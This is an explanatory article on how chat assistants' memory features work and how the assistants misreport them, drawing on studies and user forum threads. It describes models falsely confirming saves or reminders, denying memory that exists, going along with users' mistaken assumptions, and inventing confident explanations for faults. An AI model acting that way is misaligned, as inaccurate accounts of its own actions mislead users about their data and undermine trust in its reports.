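# What chat assistants say about their own memory when memory features are on or off

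## How a chat assistant is given a memory

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat assistants. A person types a message, and a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, writes the reply. Since 2024 all three companies have added memory features, which carry information from one conversation into later ones. Users can switch these features on or off.

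The assistants often describe these features wrongly. An assistant may tell a user that it has no memory while the feature is on and working (a false denial). It may report that it saved or deleted something when nothing changed (a false confirmation), or list a fact that nobody ever stored (an invented memory). Much of the evidence comes from users, as screenshots, complaints and prompts they got the assistants to print. The companies' help pages are good evidence of what a feature is meant to do, but weaker evidence of what it does on a given day.

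### Why a model starts from nothing

A language model's replies depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined during training. Software first adjusts the weights until the model predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a text. Further training on example answers and human ratings then teaches the model to answer questions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model does not go on learning while people use it. If a user tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian, for example, its weights do not change.

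Apart from some randomness in word choice, only the text given to the model changes from one reply to the next. For every reply, the product assembles one long text called the prompt. It usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's instructions and a description of any tools, followed by the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The context window is all the text the model can read while producing one reply. A single chat has continuity because the product sends the earlier messages again with each new one. A new chat has no earlier messages, so its prompt contains nothing about the user unless the product adds it.

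Engineers often call such a model "stateless", which Lin argues means only that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The product around the model can store as much as its makers like. Lin describes two opposite errors people have made about the word. One is to think the assistant records and learns from every conversation, and the other is to think each reply is an isolated event and any continuity is a trick of the interface. A person who takes "stateless" to mean that nothing persists will be wrong about all three assistants, and so will an assistant that tells a user this.

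Companies can also train later models on conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. This training is separate from the memory feature. It shapes a future model that everyone shares, so it does not explain why ChatGPT greets a user by name today.

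### Weights, context window, external store, and what the company keeps

Lin separates three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the weights encode, a lossy compression of the training data. It includes facts such as that Paris is in France, and some general, possibly outdated information about how chat assistants work. Contextual memory is the text in the context window, and lasts only while the text stays there. External memory is what the product stores outside the model, such as user profiles, notes and indexes of old chats. The product's software selects which of this to put back into the prompt.

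Logs are better treated separately when judging what an assistant can correctly say about itself, because a profile reaches the prompt and a log normally does not, although Lin counts logs as external memory too. Retention here means what the company keeps on its servers, whether or not the model ever receives it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Google keeps temporary chats for up to 72 hours, according to its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic retains even "incognito" chats on Claude's business plans for at least 30 days, and the organization's owners can still get them through data exports.

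None of that material passes through the prompt, so a model asked about it can only repeat what its training or system prompt happens to contain, however carefully it reasons. People also confuse these layers. As an example, Lin cites the American Psychological Association's warning to authors that the organization running an AI will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin would rather ask where the data is stored, who can access each layer, and what rules govern retention and reuse.

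### The prompt with memory in it

The simplest way to give a fixed model a memory is to write the memory into the prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for models with long-term memory, put this as a formula. Let M be the stored memories, a set of short statements about one user, and q the user's new message, or query. The prompt p is then one text joined to the other, and the model, with its fixed weights θ, draws its reply y from a distribution that depends on p:

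```
p = M ‖ q
y ~ f(θ, p)
```

The sign ‖ means "followed by". An invented prompt of this form, with one line of general instructions in front, might run:

```
You are a helpful assistant. Answer briefly.
Stored facts about the user: is vegetarian; has a daughter named Mia.
What should I cook tonight?
```

The middle line is the memory block. If the user switches memory off, the product can leave that line out or replace it with an off-notice, a line stating that memory is off. The model's weights are the same in every case. The model cannot look up its memory separately and compare it with the block unless the product also supplies a tool for doing so.

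Pulipaka and colleagues write that many deployed systems supply the full set of memories each time. They base this largely on system prompts that users extracted from the assistants. These prompts are decent evidence, but they aren't documentation, and companies change them without notice.

The text in the block affects replies even when it shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models between 4 and 16 memories per test case, inside a system prompt modeled on the extracted ones. When the memories belonged to a different area of life from the question, they wrongly influenced the median model's answers 53% of the time. When a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user against the evidence, the median failure rate was 97%. These numbers overstate the everyday problem, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They do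 show that a memory can shape an answer that never mentions it, so an answer that doesn't refer to stored facts is poor evidence that the assistant has none.

### Notes, summaries and searches

Products fill the M in the formula in three ways, and the differences matter for what an assistant can truthfully tell a user.

One design stores short notes and inserts them into every new conversation. ChatGPT's saved memories began this way. The model adds a note by calling a write tool, a function for storing or changing a memory. Willison (2024) describes in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* how he got ChatGPT to print its description of this tool, which OpenAI had named "bio". Users can read the notes in settings and delete them individually. The notes can miss useful information. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that saved memories depended on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction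 to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that they became outdated once the trip was over.

Another design inserts a summary of past conversations. In Claude's older memory, software condensed the user's chats into a synthesis, refreshed it every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation outside projects (separate workspaces with their own memories). OpenAI's background process, which it calls "dreaming", draws on many conversations at once, and users don't have to ask it to remember anything. A summary picks up more than a list of notes does but is harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's help page, the memory summary that users can read is a high-level view that doesn't necessarily include every detail ChatGPT can draw on.

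The remaining design leaves old chats where they are and searches them on request. Claude has a tool for searching past conversations, and the user can see in the chat when Claude calls it. The software finds passages that match the request and adds them to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Until a search runs, the prompt contains nothing from the old chats, so an assistant can say "I can't see our earlier conversations" even though it has a working tool for searching them.

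Suppose a user mentions at noon that her deadline has moved, and opens a new chat at one o'clock. With notes, the new date is in the prompt if the model saved it. With a summary that refreshes daily, the date probably isn't there yet. With search, the date is there only after the model searches for it.

All three companies have used more than one design. In April 2025, ChatGPT began combining saved memories with chat history. Claude pairs search with a stored memory, which Anthropic has changed for most users from a daily summary to a set of individual topics that Claude saves during the conversation. A user who asks "do you have memory?" may therefore be asking about two or three mechanisms, some on and some off.

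### What the switches do

A memory feature stores new information (writing) and uses information it has already stored (reading). According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), switching memory off originally stopped both.

There are now more settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists one for saved memories and another for chat history. Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but a user can turn off chat history alone. If they do, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats and the saved memories. The settings a user sees depend on their plan, region and workspace.

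Turning memory off has different effects at different companies. If a ChatGPT user turns Memory back on, OpenAI may build new memories from any chats still in the history. OpenAI may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the user's personalization settings. Anthropic lets users either pause or reset memory. Pausing keeps the existing memory but neither uses nor adds to it, and conversations held during the pause are never added later. Resetting permanently deletes the memory. Searching past chats has a separate switch, so a Claude user can pause memory and still let the assistant search old conversations.

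Temporary chats let users switch off memory for a single conversation. All three companies keep these chats from feeding into later ones, but they are less uniform about whether a temporary chat can use existing memories. OpenAI's original version used no memory at all, and the company still described it that way in April 2025. By 2026, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before the first message. A person or model that learned the old rule now has it wrong. Google and Anthropic promise that a temporary or incognito chat will not influence later ones, but that promise does not cover whether the chat can use existing memories.

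### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to forget what it has stored about her sister, and it replies, "I had one note about your sister. I've deleted it, and no copy remains." The reply contains four claims, and different evidence would settle each one.

When an assistant says it has or lacks a memory, it is making a claim about the product and its settings. The prompt may contain evidence for the claim, such as a notice that memory is off, a memory block or a search tool, and the settings page can confirm it. An assistant that falsely denies having a memory is wrong about the product or its settings.

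When an assistant says what its memory contains, it is making a claim about the external store. A model given a short list of notes may have the whole store in its prompt and be able to copy it out, but a model given a summary or a search tool has only a selection. The assistant misreports the contents if it invents a memory or presents an incomplete list as complete.

When an assistant says it has updated its memory, the statement is true only if the model called the write tool and the tool worked. Otherwise, the reply is a false confirmation. ChatGPT has displayed a "Memory updated" notice since September 2024, so users can check without relying on the wording of the reply.

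Only the company's policies and systems can show what it retains. The rules are intricate, and they change. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a saved memory that came from it. Deleting a Claude conversation used to remove it from the memory summary, but under the newer design, related memory entries stay until the user deletes them.

OpenAI and Google encourage users to ask their assistants about memory. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, and Gemini users can ask whether a reply drew on past chats (9to5Google, 2026). *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced a Google tool for importing memories from a rival assistant. The user pastes a prompt into the other assistant and copies its answer into Gemini, so any omissions or fabrications in that answer carry over to Gemini's stored memories.

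### Launches, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published dated notices for most changes to ChatGPT. It dates the launch of memory to April 2024, although it began testing the feature with a small portion of users that February. OpenAI gives the year of the 2026 redesign but not the day.

9to5Google (2025) dates Gemini's "Saved info" feature to November 2024, and Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, announced the recall of past chats. 9to5Google (2025) reported the broader "personal context" setting on August 13, 2025, and Google's *Catch up on the newest features in August’s Gemini Drop* (2025) listed it two days later. Anthropic's help page gives no launch dates for Claude's memory, so the 2025 entry for Claude is based on Pulipaka and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's documentation from that year.

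| Date | Product | Change | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 13, 2024 | ChatGPT | Test of saved memories begins | OpenAI |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved memories launch | OpenAI |
| September 5, 2024 | ChatGPT | Memory reaches Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users, with a notice at each update | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Gemini | "Saved info" stores response preferences | 9to5Google |
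| February 13, 2025 | Gemini | Paying subscribers get recall of past chats | Citron |
| April 10, 2025 | ChatGPT | Chat-history memory joins saved memories for Plus and Pro users | OpenAI |
| June 3, 2025 | ChatGPT | Free users begin to get a lighter version of chat-history memory | OpenAI |
| August 13, 2025 | Gemini | Learning from past chats, on by default; Temporary Chats | 9to5Google |
| 2025 (no day given) | Claude | Memory that updates after conversations end | Pulipaka and colleagues |
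| February 26, 2026 | Gemini | Past-chat memory starts to reach free users outside Europe | 9to5Google |
| March 26, 2026 | Gemini | Import of memories and chats from other assistants; "past chats" becomes "memory" | Sanglaji |
| 2026 (no day given) | ChatGPT | Redesign around background synthesis, with a readable summary | OpenAI |
| By September 9, 2026 (last day to export the old memory) | Claude | Topics saved during chats replace the daily summary for most users | Anthropic |

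## Denials learned before assistants had memory

In 2023, ChatGPT correctly told users that it could not remember their earlier chats, because OpenAI did not begin testing saved memories until February 2024. One large public record from those years comes from a chatbot that never gained a memory. It shows what models wrote about memory when a denial was correct.

WildChat holds 1,039,785 conversations that people had between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and had no user accounts. Its operators kept every transcript, which users had to agree to, but the chatbot's prompts never included anything from other conversations.

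### Eight conversations with a chatbot that had no memory

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched WildChat for signs that users expected abilities the chatbot lacked. They had a language model check 11,429 English-language conversations involving Python code for eight types of misconception, one type at a time, and flag anything plausible. A second model discarded about half of the candidates, and a third applied the detailed definitions. The researchers then read the remaining 754 conversations and found a prompt that fit at least one type in 450 of them. Most of these users wanted the chatbot to open a web page, do arithmetic, run code or draw a picture.

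One of the eight types was "session memory", where a user refers to a separate conversation as though the model could see it. To count, the user had to point clearly to another occasion, with words such as "last time" or "yesterday", and leave out the material the request depended on. A user who mentioned yesterday's answer and pasted it in didn't count, because pasting suggests the user knows the model needs the text.

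Eight conversations met this definition. An earlier round of the same project, which sampled 500 conversations at random, found four, only one of them clear. Neither count measures how common the belief is, because the screening may have missed cases, and the log does not show that a user expects the chatbot to remember if the user never mentions an earlier chat. The researchers also cannot distinguish a mistaken user from one who is testing the chatbot, so they call these cases potential misconceptions.

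The value of the eight lies in the replies. O'Brien and colleagues describe five of the exchanges, and the chatbot handled them quite differently:

- A user had forgotten a system message from an earlier session and wanted a reminder. The model replied that "each interaction with me is stateless", and that the user would have to supply the information again.
- Another user began by asking whether the model remembered their last conversation. It replied that it could not, and the user moved on to a new task.
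- A third user wanted the model to redo "the previous programming problem" with the answers rounded to dollars and cents. The model asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no access to the problem, and the user supplied the detail.
- A fourth pasted in a script that "you and i were working on earlier". The model described the code in general terms, and the user spent several turns trying to remind it of a collaboration it had no record of.
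- A fifth explained that a laptop had died in the middle of a conversation about physics. The model asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

Only the first two users got a correction. The user with the rounding problem got what they wanted and may well have left believing the chatbot had only needed a reminder. The user with the dead laptop had good reason to think the physics conversation was still available to the model.

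This unevenness runs through the whole sample. O'Brien and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to", and found at least one explicit refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The rate was 62.9% when users wanted images and about 25% when they wanted the model to read a web page. The researchers suggest that a model limited to text has trouble faking a picture but can easily write a summary of a page it never opened. A shared past is also easy to fake in text, but eight conversations are far too few to test whether that affects how often models refuse.

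The same logs also show two problems that resemble later complaints about memory features. In five conversations the user tried to wipe the session, usually by typing "clear", and no reply explained that the command didn't exist. One reply began "Understood!", although the earlier messages would have stayed in the context window. In another conversation a user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, and the model claimed to have set one. The chatbot had no tool to call, so both confirmations were false. At least in these OpenAI models, false confirmations are older than the memory features.

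The logs also show fairly well where the replies about memory came from. According to its public source code, the chatbot sent OpenAI only the model's name, the messages and a few settings that control randomness. So unless a user typed one, the prompt contained no statement about whether the chatbot had memory. The model that called itself stateless must have drawn that claim from its weights, perhaps helped by the absence of earlier messages. The model that offered to continue the physics conversation had the same kind of evidence but gave the opposite reply.

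The "stateless" reply was correct for this chatbot, but the model attributed statelessness to "me". O'Brien and colleagues stress that an assistant's abilities vary between providers, versions and subscription tiers, so the same sentence from the same model would mislead users of a product with saved memories.

### What users think memory is

Users are poorly placed to catch such an error because they disagree about what memory is. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about the memory of chat assistants, using ChatGPT's feature as the main example. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) Participants were 19 to 27 years old, and most were studying or working in technical or design fields. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely on the fifth of the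 material that both coded. The paper describes four mental models of memory but doesn't report how many people held each.

Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as a single conversation. One said that it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This describes the context window well and was entirely true of the WildChat chatbot, but it is wrong about an assistant with saved memories or chat-history memory switched on. Users who believe it open a new chat to "reset" an assistant stuck on a bad instruction, but with memory on, the new chat may not start blank.

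Others believed that their conversations went into the model's training data. One participant worried that the company might relabel old chats and put them "into its model for training". Companies can do this, but such training doesn't create a private record of each user that the assistant can consult. People who believe their chats are used this way are likely to misread the assistant whether it says it remembers them or not. They may take "I don't remember you" as a promise that the company hasn't trained on their data.

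Another group described memory as an active process in which the model summarizes what the user types or picks out the points worth keeping. One participant, a software engineer, imagined the model placing extracts in a separate "memory", perhaps after the user tells it to remember something, which is close to how saved memories work. The last group said they didn't know. It included regular users of chat assistants and an AI researcher who had never tried the memory function.

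Zhang and colleagues mainly set out to study privacy, and their eighteen young, mostly well-educated participants do not represent ChatGPT users, let alone users of Claude and Gemini. Still, the range of their answers suggests how people might react to a false denial. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat will probably accept the denial without checking the settings page, because it matches what they already believe. Someone who imagines a separate store of memories is more likely to notice that something is wrong.

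### How a correct denial could become a false one

Models may still deny having memory after a memory feature is added because they learned a stock description of AI assistants and repeat it about themselves. That description would have been accurate when most of the text they learned it from was written.

Training could teach this denial in two stages. A model first learns from a huge body of text, which by 2023 included articles, forum posts and published transcripts explaining that chatbots forget each conversation when it ends. WildChat is an open dataset, so the "stateless" reply is now part of the text that developers can train on. The model is then fine-tuned on example answers and human ratings. Before 2024, a person writing a model answer to "Do you remember what I told you last week?" had good reason to write "No". Raters also had good reason to mark down a reply like the one about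 the physics conversation, since it referred to a memory that didn't exist. Training models not to invent a shared past would then also have taught them to deny having one.

The second stage is partly a guess, since companies rarely publish their fine-tuning examples. If the explanation is right, denials should sound alike across companies, because the models learned from much of the same text. Denials should also be most common when the prompt contains nothing about memory, since the prompt is the other possible source of claims about memory. And as newer text describes assistants that do remember, later models should begin to make the opposite mistake and claim a memory in settings where they have none.

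The WildChat models didn't always deny having memory, which is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every model carries a fixed denial that it repeats whenever memory comes up. Denial is better described as a tendency in the weights that competes with others, such as the tendency to go along with whatever the user assumes. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on this second tendency, known as sycophancy, and suggest that it may lead an assistant to accommodate a mistaken assumption rather than correct it. A model may also deny having a memory simply because it has nothing relevant in its context, which could explain why users later complained that ChatGPT did so while its chat-history feature was on.

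### Whether models describe themselves or assistants in general

The hypothesis depends on a broader claim that a model's statements about itself mostly describe AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this claim for behavior in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how models act in a range of situations, asked the models to predict those measurements, and checked whether a model predicted its own behavior better than other models' behavior.

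They used nine behavioral tests, covering among other things demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and giving in to a user who is wrong. Each test breaks down into conditions. In the test for giving in, the model answers exam questions on a subject such as law or physics, and the user then insists that a different answer is right. Each subject is one condition, and its rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers then compared the predicted rate ŷ with the measured rate y across all the conditions of a test, using the ordinary correlation coefficient:

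```
r = Σ (ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √( Σ (ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ (yᵢ − mean y)² )
```

An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behavior, and an r of 0 means they are no guide to it. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0. The pool contained twelve entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning.

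A model might predict its own behavior well because it knows how assistants usually behave. So Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". They also averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and used the result to predict the behavior of the model under test. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its predictions about itself should be more accurate than both its predictions about agents in general and the other models' average.

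| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Given only a description, the models' predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked about as well, with a difference well within the margin of error. The other models' answers about themselves were the best predictor, though part of that advantage probably comes from averaging, since a mean of many answers is less noisy than one answer. A different comparison avoids this problem by scoring each model's answers against its own behavior and then against the other models' behavior. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, respectively.

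If the models all behaved alike, there would be nothing individual for them to know about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the individual share of a model's behavior as 1 − (r_pool / c)², where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, but it reached about 0.97 for some of the tests in which models act as agents. Even on those tests, the models' answers showed no dependable advantage in predicting their own behavior.

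The models also made poor use of evidence about themselves. When the researchers showed a model its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions improved to +0.19, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same record. Four models fine-tuned on records of their own behavior learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described the models as they had been before. A model that denies having a memory because it learned to before the feature existed would be out of date in a similar way, although there the product has changed rather than the model.

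Some of the paper's evidence points the other way. Answers based on the exact questions contained a little information that the other models' average behavior lacked (a partial correlation of +0.12), though Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. The larger models' self-descriptions were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be modestly better.

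Naming the model did change its answers in one consistent way. On tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description. It is hard to say which way such a bias would push a claim about memory, because "I don't remember anything about you" reassures a user who worries about privacy, while "of course I remember" pleases one who wants continuity.

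Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that matches the first half of the hypothesis. They think the results are consistent with models learning a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and they point out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. They did not test this explanation directly, and a shared picture could also come from companies fine-tuning their models in similar ways.

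The study measured behavioral tendencies and included no questions about whether a model had a memory, what was in it, or whether a save had gone through, so its support for the hypothesis is indirect. Memory could be harder for models to describe than these tendencies. A tendency to give in to users comes from the weights, and the models still described it in mostly generic terms. The weights contain no information about whether a user has switched on chat history, so self-knowledge would not reveal it. Memory could also be easier to describe, because having a memory feature is a single fact. A company can put that fact in the system prompt or train a model to state it, which is much easier than teaching a model how its behavior varies across dozens of situations.

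A direct test would be to ask one model "Do you remember me?" under several prompts: one with a memory block, one with a search tool, one with a notice that memory is off, and one that doesn't mention memory. If the stock description of assistants as having no memory affects the answers, denials should be most frequent under the last prompt and should still appear in some replies when there is a memory block.

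## ChatGPT's saved memories and confirmations with nothing saved

The WildChat model that claimed to have set a reminder had no tool for setting one. In February 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool for saving notes, so a reply such as "I'll remember that" could be true. Whether it is true in a given chat depends on several pieces of software as well as the model, and users have reported faults in nearly all of them.

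### How a sentence becomes a saved memory

In February 2024, Willison extracted a three-sentence description of the "bio" tool from ChatGPT's system prompt. In it, OpenAI tells the model that the tool "allows you to persist information across conversations" and instructs the model to address a message to bio and "write whatever information you want to remember". The information will then appear in future conversations in the "model set context", OpenAI's name for the memory block.

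Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, found the same wording that October and showed what a save looks like. He asked ChatGPT to remember that he was fond of cheese. A save like this one runs as follows:

1. The model writes a message addressed to bio, containing the text of the note.
2. OpenAI's software stores the note and returns a standard line to the conversation, "model set context updated".
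3. The interface shows the user a "Memory updated" label. Hovering over the label brings up the text of the note.
4. The model finishes its reply. Willison got "Got it! I'll remember that you're fond of cheese."
5. The note joins a list in the settings, under "Manage memory", where the user can read or delete it.
6. Whenever the user opens a new chat, the software copies the notes into the prompt.

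In the chat where it saves a note, the model can read its own message to the bio tool and the line the tool returned, but not the label or the settings list. According to the tool's description, the stored note appears only in later conversations. The user can see the label and the list but normally not the returned line.

Most of the evidence that this process fails comes from OpenAI's developer forum, and the posts that can be dated fall mainly into two periods. In late January and early February 2025, ChatGPT stored old or unrelated notes in place of new ones. From late April into May 2025, it stored short notes and dropped long ones. The posters rarely know how the system works inside, so their theories are weak evidence, but their observations are better because many of them compared the label with the settings list, took screenshots or repeated a test in a new chat. In both periods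 users also reported that OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged a problem, and in the spring some users posted the staff's messages.

### When the model doesn't call the tool

In *Issue with Memory Not Updating in ChatGPT*, a thread from early 2025, one user wrote that ChatGPT said it was updating its memory, but the label never appeared and the note wasn't in the list of saved memories. The simplest explanation is that the model wrote the sentence without sending anything to bio. ChatGPT's wording can also mislead users. A poster in *Fails to update memory even though it says it has* pointed out that ChatGPT answers "URL collected" when told to collect a web address, which means only that the address is in the conversation.

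The model could have avoided this kind of false confirmation, because its own messages are in the context window and none of them was sent to the bio tool.

Sometimes ChatGPT has no tool to call for saving a memory. In *Memory Not Updating in ChatGPT 4o*, a thread Agata started in early 2025, one participant tried saving in different parts of the product. Saving worked with the GPT-4o model, both in ordinary chats and inside a project, but failed with the o1 models, in a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured for some purpose) and in scheduled tasks.

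A later thread, *ChatGPT can't create new memories*, concerns GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The user had memory switched on, but a request to remember something produced no label and no note. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking replied that they had no access to memory and that the user should enable it. Another user passed on a fix from Reddit, turning off Developer Mode in the connector settings, and it worked. With Developer Mode on, the product probably left the write tool out of the prompt. In that case the models were right that they couldn't save anything and wrong only about the reason, since nothing in the prompt would have shown that memory was switched on.

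In spring 2025, a user in *ChatGPT Memory Will Not Save!* asked GPT-4o to remember a tomato allergy when giving recipes. GPT-4o lectured the user on session memory and wrongly claimed that permanent memory was off. The user made the same request to o4-mini-high, which saved the note. This case is harder to classify because only the prompt would show whether GPT-4o lacked the memory tool in that chat or had it and repeated the learned denial that earlier models gave.

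### When the tool fails

Agata asked ChatGPT several times to remember details of ongoing projects, rewording the request and trying different conversations. In some cases she saw the "Memory updated" label, but the notes weren't in the settings list. Her ChatGPT memory was 75 to 80% empty, and a trivial test note about a morning walk also vanished. An apparently older thread, *ChatGPT reports updating memory but doesn't actually do it*, describes a fault in the iPhone app that depended on how full the memory was. Saving worked after the user cleared the list, then stopped again without warning as the list filled up.

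The pattern in spring 2025 was more regular. A poster in *ChatGPT Memory Will Not Save!* saved a note that somebody had said hi, and it appeared in the list. A summary of the same person's work produced the label and no entry. On May 9, 2025, leggyfeuilleverte72 (2025), in *ChatGPT memory broken at the moment*, reported the "same problem since yesterday", and the next day codybbiggs1 (2025), in *ChatGPT Memory Will Not Save!*, wrote that it was still happening. Users then began to test the limit:

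| Text the user tried to save | Result |
|---|---|
| About 125 words listing vehicle colors | Not saved |
| "I have a green motorbike" | Saved |
| A 70-word description of a lake in summer | Not saved |
| "Inna likes apples" | Saved |
| One paragraph, submitted again and again | Saved about once in 20 attempts |

The first four results come from *ChatGPT Bugs On Saved Memory Feature*. Some people there suspected that a filter judged a note's meaning and tone, and the list of colors was an attempt to rule that out. The repeated paragraph, from the same thread, counts against both a content filter and a fixed length limit, since either should give the same result every time. Another user found that ChatGPT failed most often on notes similar to ones it had already saved. Length clearly mattered, but nobody outside OpenAI established the cause. One workaround was to paste a long summary into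 a new chat and ask ChatGPT to save it in small pieces.

OpenAI's support staff first suggested switching models, logging out, and turning memory off and on. A later reply, which a user pasted into *ChatGPT Memory Saving Issue*, described the loss of longer notes as "now recognized internally as a degradation in expected performance". According to that reply, OpenAI had not listed the problem on its public status page because it was not a full outage.

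Whether the model could have known that the save failed depends on what the bio tool returned. If bio returned its usual success message, the model had good reason to confirm the save and no way to discover the fault. If it returned an error, the model ignored a message it had received. The forum posts don't include the returned message, but the label did appear, which suggests that the software treated the call as a success.

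A user who believes a false confirmation can lose saved information. One user quoted in *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything* cleared more than 100 notes to re-enter them in a better structure, then found that the confirmed replacements weren't in the list. Copying the list into a document first would have preserved the text. But as TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* explains, users can't paste such a copy back into the memory panel. They have to ask ChatGPT to remember each item again, using the same tool that failed.

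### When the wrong note reaches the list

During the January 2025 fault, the notes saved in the settings list differed from the ones the model had written. In *ChatGPT memory broken at the moment*, a user asked ChatGPT to save that they had two cats, one of them orange. The label appeared, and hovering over it showed the right text, but the settings list had gained a reworded copy of an old note about playing the card game Magic: The Gathering in high school. Further attempts added more versions of that note, with details the user had never mentioned, such as AI opponents. Before that, ChatGPT had kept duplicating a note about medication until the user deleted it. Another person in the thread, whose last correct save was on January 25, saw the copies of one old note increase from four to eleven.

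Users didn't always recognize the replacement notes. In the thread Agata started, one user compared the list before and after making a request in a new conversation and found that ChatGPT had stored yet another note about buying a 3D printer. ChatGPT saved a note that another user played the piano by ear and could read sheet music, though that user didn't play at all. A user who kept workout logs in memory reported in *Memory Not Updating in ChatGPT 4o* that ChatGPT had saved detailed entries about a dishwasher, nicotine gum and lab results in their place. Another user had kept copies of the list and could show that the date of an event had changed from mid-November to early April.

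The note comes back in slightly different words each time, with invented details, which suggests that a language model wrote it after ChatGPT sent the correct text. A database that copied the wrong record would copy it exactly. This is only an inference, and OpenAI has not published an explanation.

Some notes also lost part of their text. One user reproduced the fault on a new account and found that, after a certain amount of material, ChatGPT shortened or garbled the last note and lost everything after it. A poster who had tried waiting, switching devices and saving simpler notes noticed one long entry with line breaks and Markdown formatting. Saving worked again as soon as the user deleted it. Deleting such an entry helped at least one other person, but another couldn't find one, and the fault returned for several who had cleared everything. By February 4 one user could save normally again,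 and noticed that a new note ended in an ellipsis where earlier ones had run on.

In one test from this period, a user asked ChatGPT what a faulty entry contained, first in the chat where they had requested the save and then in a new one. The answer in the original chat didn't match the settings list, but in the new chat ChatGPT read out the faulty entry. Each answer fit the model's prompt, which contained the text it had sent to bio in the original chat and whatever was actually stored in the new one. Even in the new chat, the model couldn't tell that the user had never said what the entry recorded.

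In January 2025, asking in a new chat was a good way to check whether ChatGPT had saved something. This has been less reliable since April 2025, because ChatGPT can now get the same fact from the earlier conversation even if it never saved the note.

### When a stored note doesn't reach the model

There is less evidence for this kind of failure. The user who started the thread *Fails to update memory even though it says it has* added preferences by hand and found that ChatGPT didn't follow most of them. ChatGPT may not have received the preferences, or it may have received them and didn't follow them, and a user can't tell which from the replies.

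The best-supported case involves the memory store. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI began investigating missing ChatGPT memories on November 6, 2025. OpenAI later reported on its status page that it had recovered memories for some affected users, and that people who had created new ones during the incident might still see gaps. A model answering an affected user would have received a prompt without the missing memories, so a reply that it had no notes on the subject would have described its prompt accurately. That prompt would have looked the same as the prompt of a person who had never saved any memories.

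The settings list isn't a perfect check either. One user in *ChatGPT reports updating memory but doesn't actually do it* found that ChatGPT sometimes recalled notes that weren't in the list. Another, in *ChatGPT memory broken at the moment*, saw an empty list in the desktop app while the list was filling up on the website and in the Android app.

Changes to the memory settings may also not affect a chat that is already open. After one user switched memory off in the mobile app, ChatGPT kept trying to save notes in the current conversation but not in a new one. Most likely, the open chat still had the old prompt, which included the bio tool.

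### ChatGPT's explanations of the fault

Several people asked ChatGPT why saving had failed and got confident answers. In spring 2025, according to a user in *ChatGPT Memory Will Not Save!*, it replied under the heading "Only Brutal Truth" that OpenAI had removed its ability to save notes for every account in the week of April 20. It gave reasons including legal compliance and preventing abuse. Another poster then reported that the ability was back, and other users were saving short notes throughout the following weeks. During the earlier fault, ChatGPT had told a different user that one large project had taken up most of the memory space and "started to override or overshadow" a smaller one.

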